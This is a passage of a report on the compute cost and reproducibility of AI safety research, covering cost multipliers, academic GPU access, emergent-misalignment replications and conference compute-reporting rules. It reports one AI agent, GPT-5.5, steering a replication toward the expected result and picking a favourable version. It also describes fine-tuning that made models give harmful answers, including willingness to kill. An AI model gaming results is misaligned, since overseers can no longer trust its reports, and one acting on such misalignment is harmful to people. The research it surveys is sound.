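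The $294,000 figure for R1 can mislead in a similar way, because it leaves out the cost of the pretrained model R1 started from. With that included, the total was about $5.9 million, or 20 times as much. A reader who sees only the lower figure might think a university department could build a reasoning model from scratch for that amount. Most fine-tuning papers also leave out the cost of the starting model, though this matters less when that model is free to download.

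### How much development adds

DeepSeek has not published the cost of its earlier research, so outsiders can only estimate it using a ratio from better-documented projects. If development takes a share *s* of a project's total compute, the total is 1/(1 − *s*) times the compute used in the final run.

| Project | Basis for the figure | Total compute ÷ final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Smaller versions of the model only | At least 1.14 |
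| OPT-175B | Developers' rough estimate | About 2 |
| Earlier OLMo models | Developers' records | About 2 |
| BLOOM | Share of the project's energy | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | Logged GPU-hours | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, whole project | Logged GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Olmo 3, each later stage | Logged GPU-hours | More than 11 |

The OLMo ratios come from the two studies by Morrison and colleagues. Cottier and colleagues collected the evidence on the other three. They also used an estimate that Meta's AI infrastructure was used half as much for experimentation as for training, and settled on a 90% range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2.

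That range now looks low for models with many training stages. Olmo 3 falls outside it, and Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, concluded that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. The rest would include basic research and unreleased models, so dividing the $5 billion by the cost of the final runs would not give a fair multiplier for any one model.

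At $2 an hour, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost between $6.7 million and $22 million with the range from Cottier and colleagues, and $31 million with Olmo 3's ratio. None of these figures is evidence about DeepSeek itself, which may have been unusually economical or wasteful.

A multiplier raises an estimate and also makes it less certain. Suppose an outsider prices the 16,000 hours at $2.74 each and thinks the resulting $44,000 is right to within a factor of two, giving a range of $22,000 to $88,000. Multiplying by 2.2 to cover the whole project raises the central estimate to about $96,000, but the multiplier is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2.5, and the range becomes $38,000 to $240,000.

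If the project was mostly fine-tuning, the multiplier might be as high as the 11 from Olmo 3's later stages. With a range of 1.2 to 11 instead, the project could have cost anywhere from $43,000 to $590,000. An estimate that wide is of little use, except to show that the paper could have settled the question by including one line from the project's billing records.

Those records are useful because authors often use more GPUs than their papers mention, as the survey by Hao and colleagues found. Dividing the $476,000 compute contract for *Deep Ignorance* by the roughly 65,000 GPU-hours behind its released models gives about $7.30 an hour, which is above even Amazon's on-demand rate in October 2026. Either the hourly rate was high or the contract also paid for many hours that did not go into the released models, such as pilots, failed runs and idle time. At $2.74 an hour, which may not be what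 the project paid, the contract would have bought about 174,000 hours. That is 2.7 times the hours behind the released models, which happens to match BLOOM's ratio.

Unreported development can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, the GPU-hours for what appears to be the paper's own method include a search over four values of one setting and the selection of the final model. For many competing methods, the paper infers the hours from published training scripts, which normally describe only the run that worked. The comparison may therefore understate the compute used to develop the competing methods.

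### Staff, data and storage

Compute is often only about half the cost of developing a large model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. Hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%.

The staff figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues counted the people listed on each paper and guessed what share of their time each person had spent on the project, usually with a median of 20%. They suspect that their estimate for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 listed contributors, is too high, even though they assumed that many of those people did very little.

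Staff probably account for a larger share of the cost of a typical safety project, because such a project uses less compute. Cottier and colleagues assumed median pay of $330,000 a year for a researcher at a leading company. At that rate, about seven weeks of one researcher's pay would cover the 16,000 GPU-hours. University salaries are much lower, but most academic experiments also use far fewer than 16,000 GPU-hours. In the $880 API test, a few days of anyone's time would cost more than the tokens.

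The cost of data can't be estimated from compute figures. Casper and colleagues point out that generating text with a model costs little but takes compute. Text written by people can be expensive without using any compute, so a safety team that pays biologists to write test questions could spend most of its budget without using a GPU-hour. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring data out of their estimates, along with data-centre buildings and other infrastructure beyond the training cluster.

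Storage is usually cheap, but recording a model's internal activity can make it a real expense. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, activity from 50 million tokens takes up about 230 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing that costs about $5 a month at around two cents per gigabyte. Recording a billion tokens at all 26 layers would take about 120,000 gigabytes and cost $2,400 a month for as long as the researchers keep the data available for others to check.

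## Does a compute figure show who could repeat an experiment?

A compute figure can show that a group has too little hardware to repeat an experiment, but a group with enough hardware may still fail if it also needs a model it can't get, data that nobody released or months of skilled work.

A group repeating an experiment needs hardware with enough memory to hold the model, enough GPU-hours on that hardware, and enough time to finish while the answer is still useful.

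### From GPU-hours to calendar time

The conversion to calendar time is

days = GPU-hours / (24 × number of GPUs)

One *Deep Ignorance* model needs about 16,000 H100-hours by the operation count, and testing the effect of filtering takes at least two models.

| Number of H100s | Days for one model | Days for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 1,333 |
| 4 | 167 | 333 |
| 8 | 83 | 167 |
| 128 | 5 | 10 |

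These are best cases, because the formula assumes that the work divides evenly and that nobody else needs the GPUs. Slower chips would take longer. Salunkhe and colleagues treated an hour on an A100 as about a third of an hour on an H100, and at that rate a single model would take four A100s about 520 days.

Memory is a stricter limit, because a group that has too little can't compensate by waiting longer. A model stored in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes per parameter. Updating every parameter with a standard training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores the planned change to each parameter, running averages of past changes and a more precise copy of the parameter itself. Training small adapters on a frozen model takes little more memory than running the model.

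| | 6.9 billion parameters | 32 billion | 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model or training adapters | 14 GB | 64 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Updating every parameter | 110 GB | 512 GB | 10,700 GB |

The text being processed also needs memory. Four H100s with 80 GB each have 320 GB in total. That is enough to train a *Deep Ignorance* model, though it would take half a year, or to train adapters for a 32-billion-parameter model. A 671-billion-parameter model would not fit without heavy compression.

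### What hardware do researchers have?

Four GPUs is a realistic number for an academic group. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The accepted foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues studied also used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers.

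Respondents to the Hao survey reported a median project length of 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for 123 days provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, roughly three-quarters of what one *Deep Ignorance* model needs. Real projects will usually get less, since GPUs sit idle while people write code and read results.

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2026. Where they could determine an open-weight model's size, the median was 8 billion parameters. A model that size takes up 16 GB and fits on one data-centre GPU. This is consistent with hardware limiting researchers' choice of models, but convenience and habit probably play a part too, so the median doesn't directly measure what hardware researchers have.

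Many researchers also share a university cluster. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one GPU for every three users. Some users never need a GPU, which leaves more for the rest, but four GPUs for half a year would still be far more than an equal share.

Getting access to a cluster also takes effort. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) lists 87 academic clusters. At 49, applicants must apply through a research project they belong to. Twelve require most outsiders to submit a proposal for peer review, ten serve only particular research groups, and nine require only a simple request. A student who wants to check someone else's paper may therefore struggle to get time on a cluster, even if it has plenty of capacity.

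Public schemes in the United States help some people who lack hardware. ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, offers small allocations quickly and large ones after competitive review. People at more than 2,000 institutions have used it. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

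But the best-equipped universities get most of the shared computing time. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class, used about three-quarters of the time on these national resources between 2014 and 2023. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. Ordinary grants have also become harder to win. The NSF funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%.

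The kind of support a group receives can affect which experiments it can repeat. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked the funding statements of 104,226 scientific papers to the AI models used in them. Papers supported by credits from cloud or API companies used open-weight models less often than other papers, while those supported by donated hardware or supercomputer time used and modified them more often. This is a correlation, and researchers may apply for the support that suits their plans. Still, a group with only API credits can't repeat an experiment on a model's internal activity.

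### A cheap result: emergent misalignment

Other groups can follow up on a result quickly when they need little hardware, as they did with emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people.

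Other researchers soon found the effect in open-weight models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters, by training an adapter on about 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. They cut off examples at 2,048 tokens, so one pass through the data used at most about 12 million tokens. By the formula for adapters, that takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or half an hour on one H100 at 40% utilisation. At 10% utilisation, it would still take only about two hours and cost less than $6 at October 2026 transaction prices.

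Rao and colleagues then tested whether they could reverse the misalignment. Training the model on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to work, and it stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, so much of the apparent improvement had come from the difference in length.

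In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied six open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, the share of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. They released their code, data and trained models, so others can check their measurements without repeating the training.

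Other follow-ups have similarly modest requirements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models, the smallest of which include Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers six models and uses common ways to save memory, such as processing two examples at a time and storing the optimizer's running averages in 8-bit form. *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation* was a course project by two Stanford students, Banks and Huang. They used one model and one training run, and they name both as limitations.

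The largest follow-up needed much more memory, but probably not much more compute. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open-weight models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 code examples each. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. Even if every example were 2,048 tokens long, training it once would take only about one H100-hour at 40% utilisation.

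However, storing that model in 16-bit format takes at least 17 H100s, which the GPU-hours alone would not show. In practice, that means renting three eight-GPU servers, which cost about $96 an hour in total at Runpod's October 2026 list price. Many grants could cover a few hours of rental, but a group with four GPUs and no cloud budget could not run the experiment.

### Costly results: pretraining and production models

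*Deep Ignorance* is hard to repeat. The researchers changed the pretraining data, so testing the whole method would take nearly a year on four H100s.

Checking parts of the paper takes much less compute, because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. Their longest fine-tuning attack would take around nine H100-hours, or a little over two hours on four GPUs, so an outsider could try new attacks on the filtered models in an afternoon. But the outsider would be relying on the original pretraining, so they couldn't tell whether a newly pretrained pair of models would differ in the same way.

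*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's study of how to train Claude to behave better, started from production-trained Claude models that outsiders can't download. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment however many GPUs they had, so compute is the wrong measure of who could repeat it.

Outsiders could try the same recipe on an open-weight model. Training adapters for a 32-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens, the size of Anthropic's most efficient dataset, would take about 15 minutes on one H100. They would first have to find an open-weight model that misbehaves in a similar way and produce a comparable set of conversations. A success would show that the recipe works more widely, but a failure would be little evidence about whether it had worked on Claude.

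### When does a smaller repeat test the original?

A failed repeat on a smaller model counts against the original result only if there is good reason to expect the effect at that size. For example, in Schreiber and Goldstein's results, only two of the 12 open-weight models trained on insecure code became misaligned in both of two runs with different random starting points, and both models had more than 200 billion parameters. But after training on reckless medical advice, all 12 did worse on the alignment test.

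A group that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on insecure code and found no effect would therefore have learned little about GPT-4o. Finding no effect with bad medical advice would be more surprising and would deserve a closer look. But the medical version is a weaker test of the original idea, because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test questions about harm and safety.

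The 200-billion-parameter threshold is uncertain. Three more models became misaligned in only one of their two runs, including one with 30 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. The correlation between size and misalignment for insecure code is based on 13 models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Li and colleagues also measured misaligned behaviour in 32-billion-parameter models they had trained on insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scores 0.217 for susceptibility, compared with 0.197 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

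The teams probably disagree partly because they measured the effect differently. Schreiber and Goldstein compared every model with a copy trained on secure code and required a statistically significant difference in average scores. A team that counts individual harmful answers could find an effect that this test misses. The choice of questions also matters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

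A convincing small repeat would train both the main model and the comparison model at least twice, making at least four training runs for each model tested. It would also keep the original format and length of the training examples, since both changed the results in the later studies. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this would still take only a few GPU-hours. Testing several model sizes would be better, because a trend across sizes gives some indication of what would happen in a larger model.

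Shrinking a pretraining experiment is harder. Pretraining two 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, would take under two days on four H100s. But models that small would probably do little better than chance on a difficult biology test. Unless the unfiltered model learns the dangerous material, the two models' scores will be similar whether or not the filter works.

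The group could instead keep the model at 6.9 billion parameters and use less text. With the 11,800 GPU-hours from the typical project, it could train both models on about 200 billion tokens each, compared with 550 billion in the original. Before starting, it would want to know whether an unfiltered model already does well enough on the biology test after that much training. It could find out with almost no compute from test scores partway through the original training.

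### Is compute the main barrier?

Compute is the main barrier to repeating pretraining experiments, but often not to repeating other safety research. The GPU time for most emergent misalignment experiments costs less than a meal. For experiments on closed models, the hardest part may be getting access to the same model again.

Companies regularly withdraw old models. Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one version that the company had withdrawn or announced it would retire, and 34.3% relied on at least one that it had already withdrawn. For 1,348 papers, the companies had withdrawn every closed model of theirs that the paper used, so nobody could rerun those parts of the work through an official service.

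These figures come from language-processing papers, and safety papers may differ. The figures are also imprecise. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models specified an exact version, and Dong and colleagues often had to assign a retirement date from a general name such as "GPT-4". They consider their totals a lower bound because they could not match many other mentions to any version.

A model can also become unavailable before its retirement. Dong and colleagues cite the example of Anthropic's Fable model, which the US government suspended access to in 2026. They also note that companies block some requests about biological, chemical and nuclear risks, which could stop a safety researcher from repeating a test of those risks.

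Attempts to reproduce a study may often fail even when the model still runs. Dong and colleagues cite a check of 85 studies based on OpenAI models, none of which could be fully reproduced. The causes included withdrawn models and changed software versions. However, full reproduction is a strict standard, and a study's main finding can hold even if the study doesn't meet it.

Missing data can stop a replication too, even one that needs little compute. If authors describe their training examples but don't release them, a replicator has to write new ones. The answer-length problem that Rao and colleagues found illustrates the risk that a new dataset could match the description and still lead to a different result. The two groups might then spend weeks finding out why they disagree, even if neither made a mistake.

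Labour is often the largest expense. The median project in the Hao survey had four contributors. If only one of them worked on it full time, at a total cost to the university of $100,000 a year, 123 days of labour would cost about $34,000. Running four H100s for those 123 days would cost about $32,000 at $2.74 an hour per GPU. A replication should need less labour than the original project, because the original researchers have already chosen the question and the method. But someone replicating a small fine-tuning study might spend $10 on GPUs and still need several weeks to work out details that the paper omits.

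### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents could reduce that labour cost considerably. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained to repeat experiments from published papers. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and delegates programming to a larger coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and asked an AI agent to recreate it by running the experiment. The agent had one hour, internet access and one-seventh of an H200, a GPU with more memory than the H100. If the full experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version. Another agent inspected the code and results and gave a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as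 support for the paper's claim and scientific honesty.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. These are win rates against other agents, not the share of papers Faraday replicated. The 60% is better evidence of general ability because Faraday had practised on the machine-learning tasks during training, but had not trained on the papers behind the 68 science tasks.

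The scores are only a rough guide to quality. On tasks where two versions of the automatic judge disagreed, the judge's rankings correlated at 0.19 with those of human experts. The experts did not agree much with one another either, with a correlation of 0.30. In another check, Falck and colleagues picked 41 cases in which the judge clearly favoured Faraday, and experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them.

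The compute limit, one-seventh of an H200, rules out many safety experiments. That share has at most 20 GB of memory, while the model Rao and colleagues used needs 28 GB in 16-bit format. All the agents scored lower on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is partly because newer experiments use more compute and are harder to scale down sensibly. One author reviewed Faraday's version of their own experiment and thought the agent had probably chosen too easy a problem.

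Falck and colleagues also ran eight tasks at full scale, and Faraday beat Claude on five of them. Each task could use up to eight B300s, a newer and faster GPU, for up to eight hours. That maximum of 64 GPU-hours is enough for a typical emergent misalignment experiment but far too little to pretrain a *Deep Ignorance* model.

For small experiments, agents may soon make checking the work more expensive than doing it. Even if an H200 cost $7 an hour, Faraday's share of one would cost only $1 per attempt, plus the cost of the coding agent's tokens. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 to rank three or six attempts at a task, which is £25 to £50 per attempt.

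Someone has to check the agent's work, because an agent can produce the right figure in the wrong way. In one task, the original researchers had trained a small network to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed, Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's parameters by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the expected result and then selected a favourable version.

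Failed replications also need checking, because Faraday failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues are confident were sound. They therefore don't treat its failures as evidence against the original papers. A safety team could cheaply have an agent try every small experiment in its field, but people would still need to work out which failures point to a real problem.

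## What do conferences require authors to report, and do they comply?

Most large AI conferences with a rule about compute let authors decline to follow it if they say so. NeurIPS expects the most detail in the paper itself, including hardware, running times and total compute. In 2026, CVPR made every author submit a separate form, but only the hardware questions were compulsory. Reporting has improved at language-processing conferences since they introduced checklists, but it is hard to tell how much of this the checklists caused.

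### Question 8 at NeurIPS

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to their paper and rejects papers without one. In question 8, authors state whether the paper gives enough information about the type of chips, memory and running time to reproduce each experiment. They answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (for papers without experiments) and add a short justification. NeurIPS accepts a "No" if the authors give a good reason. Reviewers can see the answers.

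The guidelines under the question are more detailed than the question itself. They state that a paper should give the compute for each run, estimate the total and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. An author who lists the chip, memory and hours for every experiment but gives no total can therefore truthfully answer "Yes" without following the guidelines.

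Even full compliance reveals little about development compute, because authors only have to disclose whether there was any. A project like Olmo 3, where most of the compute went to development, could comply with one sentence saying that it used more compute than the paper reports, without saying how much more.

The guidelines mention CPUs, GPUs, internal clusters and cloud providers, but not APIs. Authors who test a closed model therefore have no obvious instruction to report tokens or prices. This is a serious omission for safety research because many of its experiments involve closed models.

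### What a "Yes" can mean

Three papers from 2026 that include the checklist show how differently authors interpret question 8. *BEAST3D* analyses animal behaviour from video, *TF-PRVR* is about searching for videos, and *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* uses the output of existing vision models to estimate the state of a system. None is a safety paper, so the table also includes *LPS-Bench*, the test of computer-using agents.

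| Paper | Answer | Information the authors point to |
|---|---|---|
| *BEAST3D* | No | An estimate for pretraining, but none for the later tasks |
| *TF-PRVR* | Yes | The "GPU/CPU environment" |
| *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* | Yes | Cluster, processor type, cores, memory, storage and a range of running times |
| *LPS-Bench* | Yes | Four A40s, about 672 GPU-hours and about 5,000 yuan spent on APIs |

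*BEAST3D* answers "No" but estimates the compute for its pretraining stage. *TF-PRVR* answers "Yes" and describes the machine, but its answer omits running time, which the question specifically lists. The times may appear elsewhere in the paper. Counting "Yes" answers would wrongly rank *TF-PRVR* above *BEAST3D* and penalise authors who read the question more strictly.

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* gives a serious answer to the question, with a justification that refers to an appendix on the hardware and to further results on how running time and memory grow with the size of the problem. But readers can't calculate the total running time from a range unless they also know how many runs there were and how long they tended to take. A hundred runs of one to ten hours each could take anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 hours in total.

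These four answers illustrate the range and can't show how common each kind of answer is.

### Other conferences' rules

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, asks authors in its Responsible NLP Checklist whether they reported the number of parameters, the total computational budget (e.g., GPU-hours) and the computing infrastructure. This question is closer than the NeurIPS one to what a reader needs for an estimate, because it mentions parameters and a total. But it doesn't define "total", so authors may differ on whether to include failed runs.

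AAAI, a general AI conference, has a reproducibility checklist that covers the chips, memory, operating system and software versions used. It also covers the number of runs behind each result and the number of values tried for each setting during development. Those two numbers would help an outsider estimate development compute, but the checklist has no item for how long a run took, so a paper could satisfy every item without disclosing its GPU-hours.

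| Conference | Hardware | Running time or total compute | Development compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Yes | Both | Whether there was any |
| ACL Rolling Review | Yes | Total | Unclear |
| AAAI | Yes | Neither | Number of settings tried |
| CVPR 2026 form | Yes | Optional | Optional |

The ACL and AAAI rows describe the 2025 rules. That year, ICLR encouraged authors to add a short statement on reproducibility, and ICML required one on the paper's broader impact. Neither statement had to mention compute, so NeurIPS was the only one of the three conferences in the public tally of safety papers with a specific question about compute.

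### The CVPR 2026 form

CVPR's Compute Reporting Form, the most ambitious of these schemes, was introduced as an experiment to gather data on how much compute computer-vision research requires and to encourage efficiency. Emma Strubell, who led the 2019 study of energy use in language processing, co-chaired the committee that ran it. The form has five sections for authors to fill in, followed by instructions for calculating FLOP.

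| Section | Main contents | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Type and number of processors, memory, storage, own cluster or cloud | Yes |
| 2. Task and compute | Model size, GPU and CPU hours or FLOP for the main result, improvement over a rival method | No |
| 3. Further details | Development compute by stage, project dates, number format | No |
| 4. Logs | Anonymised records from Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments | No |
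| 5. Verification | Confirmation of accuracy, and space for comments | Yes |

CVPR estimated that the two required sections would take five minutes to complete and the second section another 10 to 15. Neither required section has a field for running time, so readers can't work out from them how much compute anyone used.

Authors could avoid giving even that much. Three weeks before the deadline, CVPR clarified that everyone had to submit the form, but that authors who could not or preferred not to share their compute data could explain why in the comments instead. It listed lack of time, trade secrets, competition and institutional policy as possible reasons.

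One completed form, from a workshop paper on object detection, shows what the minimum looks like. It is in the supplementary material of the CVPR workshop proceedings. The authors reported using one A100 with 80 GB of memory on a shared academic cluster. They listed the system's total memory and storage type as unknown, left every field for hours and FLOP blank, and ticked the box confirming that the information was accurate. They also volunteered that they had trained with 16-bit numbers, which would help an outsider choose the right peak speed, but the total compute can't be calculated from that speed without a running time.

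The third section would have been the most useful to outside analysts. It divides development compute into training from scratch, fine-tuning, distillation, searches over settings, ablations, inference and failed experiments, and includes the number of configurations tested in the searches and ablations. If many authors had filled it in, analysts would no longer have to rely on a development multiplier taken from a few unusually well-documented language models.

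### Problems with the form's measurements

In the form's second section, authors calculate efficiency by dividing their compute by the percentage improvement over the strongest rival method. The form gives the example of a method that takes 1,000 hours and improves a score by 58.55%, or about 17 hours for each 1% of improvement.

This ratio depends on how authors express their result. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 90% to 95% using 1,000 hours of compute. That is a relative improvement of 5.6%, or 180 hours per point. But the same method cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, which is a 50% improvement, or 20 hours per point. The method looks nine times as efficient when measured by error rate, although the experiment is the same. CVPR planned to compare papers only within similar task categories, which would help if all authors in a category used the same measure.

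The ratio also doesn't work for one of the most useful kinds of efficiency research. If a method matches a baseline's accuracy with a tenth of the compute, the improvement in accuracy is zero and the ratio is undefined. Many safety experiments would have the same problem, because a paper that measures how often a model misbehaves may have no baseline to improve on.

The unit for time is also awkward, because authors can report "GPU+CPU hours" as a single sum, even though an hour on a CPU and an hour on a data-centre GPU involve very different amounts of calculation.

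The FLOP instructions in CVPR's form could lead authors to report about half the true figure. They include sample code for four measuring tools, two of which, fvcore and thop, count a multiplication and the following addition as one operation. The sample code labels their output as FLOP, so an author who copied it would need to roughly double the result. The form explains this conversion elsewhere, but it also describes the differences between tools as slight.

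The form's rule for training is to multiply the forward pass by three, which agrees with the 6ND formula. However, the form wrongly attributes one of the three parts to the "gradient update" instead of the backward pass.

### Secrecy, awards and deletion

CVPR promised that reviewers and area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, would never see the forms. This protects authors from a reviewer who thinks a small experiment is unimpressive or a large one is wasteful. But it also means nobody who has read the paper checks the form against it. At NeurIPS, a reviewer can at least notice when a "Yes" answer refers to an appendix with no running times.

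The conference's pages differ on who could see the data. The guidelines give access to a separate Compute Reporting Committee, while the CVPR clarification restricts it to the program chairs, who run paper selection. The forms could not influence acceptance decisions, but according to the clarification, the chairs might later compare the hardware figures with those decisions and with reviewers' scores, which could help explain the decisions.

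CVPR also promised to delete the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. The conference ended on 7 June 2026, so the deletion is due in early December. After that, nobody can use the original records to check whether the GPU counts on the forms match those in the papers. Such a check would have been valuable because many authors in the Hao survey gave a different number from the one in their paper. It would also have covered thousands of papers and relied less on authors' memories than the survey did.

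The conference offered three awards to persuade authors to fill in the optional sections. Two were for efficiency and required sections 1 to 3. The third, Compute Transparency Champion, also required the anonymised logs. At least two groups received it. DECaDE (2026), a research centre at the University of Surrey, announced the award for TokenTrace, a method for tracing creative influences in AI-generated images. PolyU's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) lists six recipients for another paper.

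The efficiency awards probably drew more responses to the optional sections from groups whose methods used little compute, since groups that had used thousands of GPUs had little to gain by answering. Averages from those sections could therefore understate how much compute the field uses. Authors competing for an award also had an incentive to report low figures, and they could enter without submitting logs.

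### What the CVPR data showed

CVPR announced the release of its Compute Report on 28 October 2026. The findings below come from second-hand accounts of results the organisers presented at the conference in June, and these accounts don't give response rates.

*61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's newsletter, describes the main result as a strong correlation between higher GPU counts and acceptance. Its author thinks this is because groups with more GPUs can run more experiments and so have more chances to find something that works. This is plausible, but the author's evidence is personal experience and the number of award-winning papers with industry authors.

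The compulsory part of the form can't be used to test that explanation, because it records how many GPUs a group used but not how many experiments it ran. Groups with more GPUs may also have more staff, more experienced authors or better data. The optional third section includes the number of configurations tested, so it could help for authors who filled it in. Hao and colleagues found a similar association between GPU access and acceptance across eight conferences, but the same other differences between groups could explain it.

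Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026), in a republished summary, gives an average of four GPUs per researcher and 40 GB of memory per project. Both figures are probably mislabelled, because the form collected the number of GPUs per paper and the memory per GPU. "Average" may also mean the median, which was four GPUs in the Hao study.

Even with perfect records, the form would cover only one vision conference, though a large one. CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) lists 16,092 valid submissions, about a quarter of which were accepted. A full set of forms would include the rejected papers, which most studies of compute reporting don't cover.

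The pilot may have ended after one year. CVPR's list of what is new for 2027 authors omits the compute form, although it includes a limit of 25 papers per person that continues from 2026. This is weak evidence, since the list need not include every continuing rule.

The 2027 guidelines are much stricter about disclosing AI use. Every paper must state whether and how the authors used language models or other generative AI tools, and CVPR will reject without review any paper that omits this statement. The statement doesn't count towards the page limit. Conferences can therefore enforce a disclosure rule when they want to, although it's easier to check that a statement exists than that it is true.

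### Do requirements increase reporting?

The most direct evidence comes from natural language processing, whose main conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to it. They found evidence that authors reported more about efficiency, settings and other experimental details after the checklist was introduced. Submissions with more "Yes" answers were also accepted more often.

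Neither result proves that the checklist worked. Reporting might have improved anyway, because researchers were already arguing for better disclosure and more experiments were using expensive hardware. Careful authors may write better papers and also report more details, which could explain the link with acceptance. That link also gives authors a reason to answer "Yes", even when the paper lacks the information, if they believe that reviewers reward that answer.

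Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers naming a GPU model has risen since 2020. Checklists may have contributed, but the data don't establish this because checklists were in use for most of that period, so there is no good baseline from before the rule. Some of the rise could also come from theoretical papers or small experiments becoming less common.

Reporting rates also varied widely between conferences with similar rules. EMNLP and NAACL belong to the same family of conferences and have used much the same checklists, but EMNLP papers named a GPU model far more often than NAACL papers. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since NAACL doesn't meet every year and its papers therefore come from a different mix of years. A gap like this between two conferences with different rules wouldn't be enough to show that the rules caused it.

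Authors seem to comply with the easy part of the request more often than the useful part. The 2020 checklist covered average running time, and its successor covers the total budget. Yet most of the GPU-using papers that Chen and colleagues checked by hand contained no indication of how much compute was used. They also warn that the papers with such details are probably not a random subset. An estimate of the field's compute based only on those papers could therefore be biased, with no simple way to tell in which direction.

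At NeurIPS 2025, where question 8 applied, McGinness and colleagues found that about 40% of papers reported computational cost in some form. Theoretical papers can correctly answer "N/A", so this figure is not a compliance rate. If a fifth of the papers had no experiments and none of those mentioned cost, the rate among the rest would be 50%. Salunkhe and colleagues had to work out GPU-hours from other information for most of the NeurIPS papers they studied. Question 8 has not produced complete reporting, though the rate might have been lower without it.

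A better test would compare a conference that introduces a rule with a similar one that doesn't. Researchers could measure the share of CVPR papers that gave running times in 2025 and 2026, and do the same for another vision conference that had no form. If reporting rose by ten percentage points at CVPR and by seven at the other conference, the form's effect would be closer to three points than ten. This comparison would assume that, without the form, reporting would have changed equally at both conferences.

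A conference could avoid that assumption by randomly giving half its authors a detailed set of fields and the other half the usual yes-or-no question, then comparing what their papers contained. Comparing only the authors' answers would not be enough, since more detailed questions might only make people more careful about answering "Yes".

### Research that no conference reviews

These rules don't apply to a report that a company publishes only on its own website. *Teaching Claude Why* could omit model sizes, hardware and GPU-hours without Anthropic having to tick "No" or explain the omission. The rules don't apply to many preprints either, although authors sometimes leave a completed conference checklist in the version they post online.

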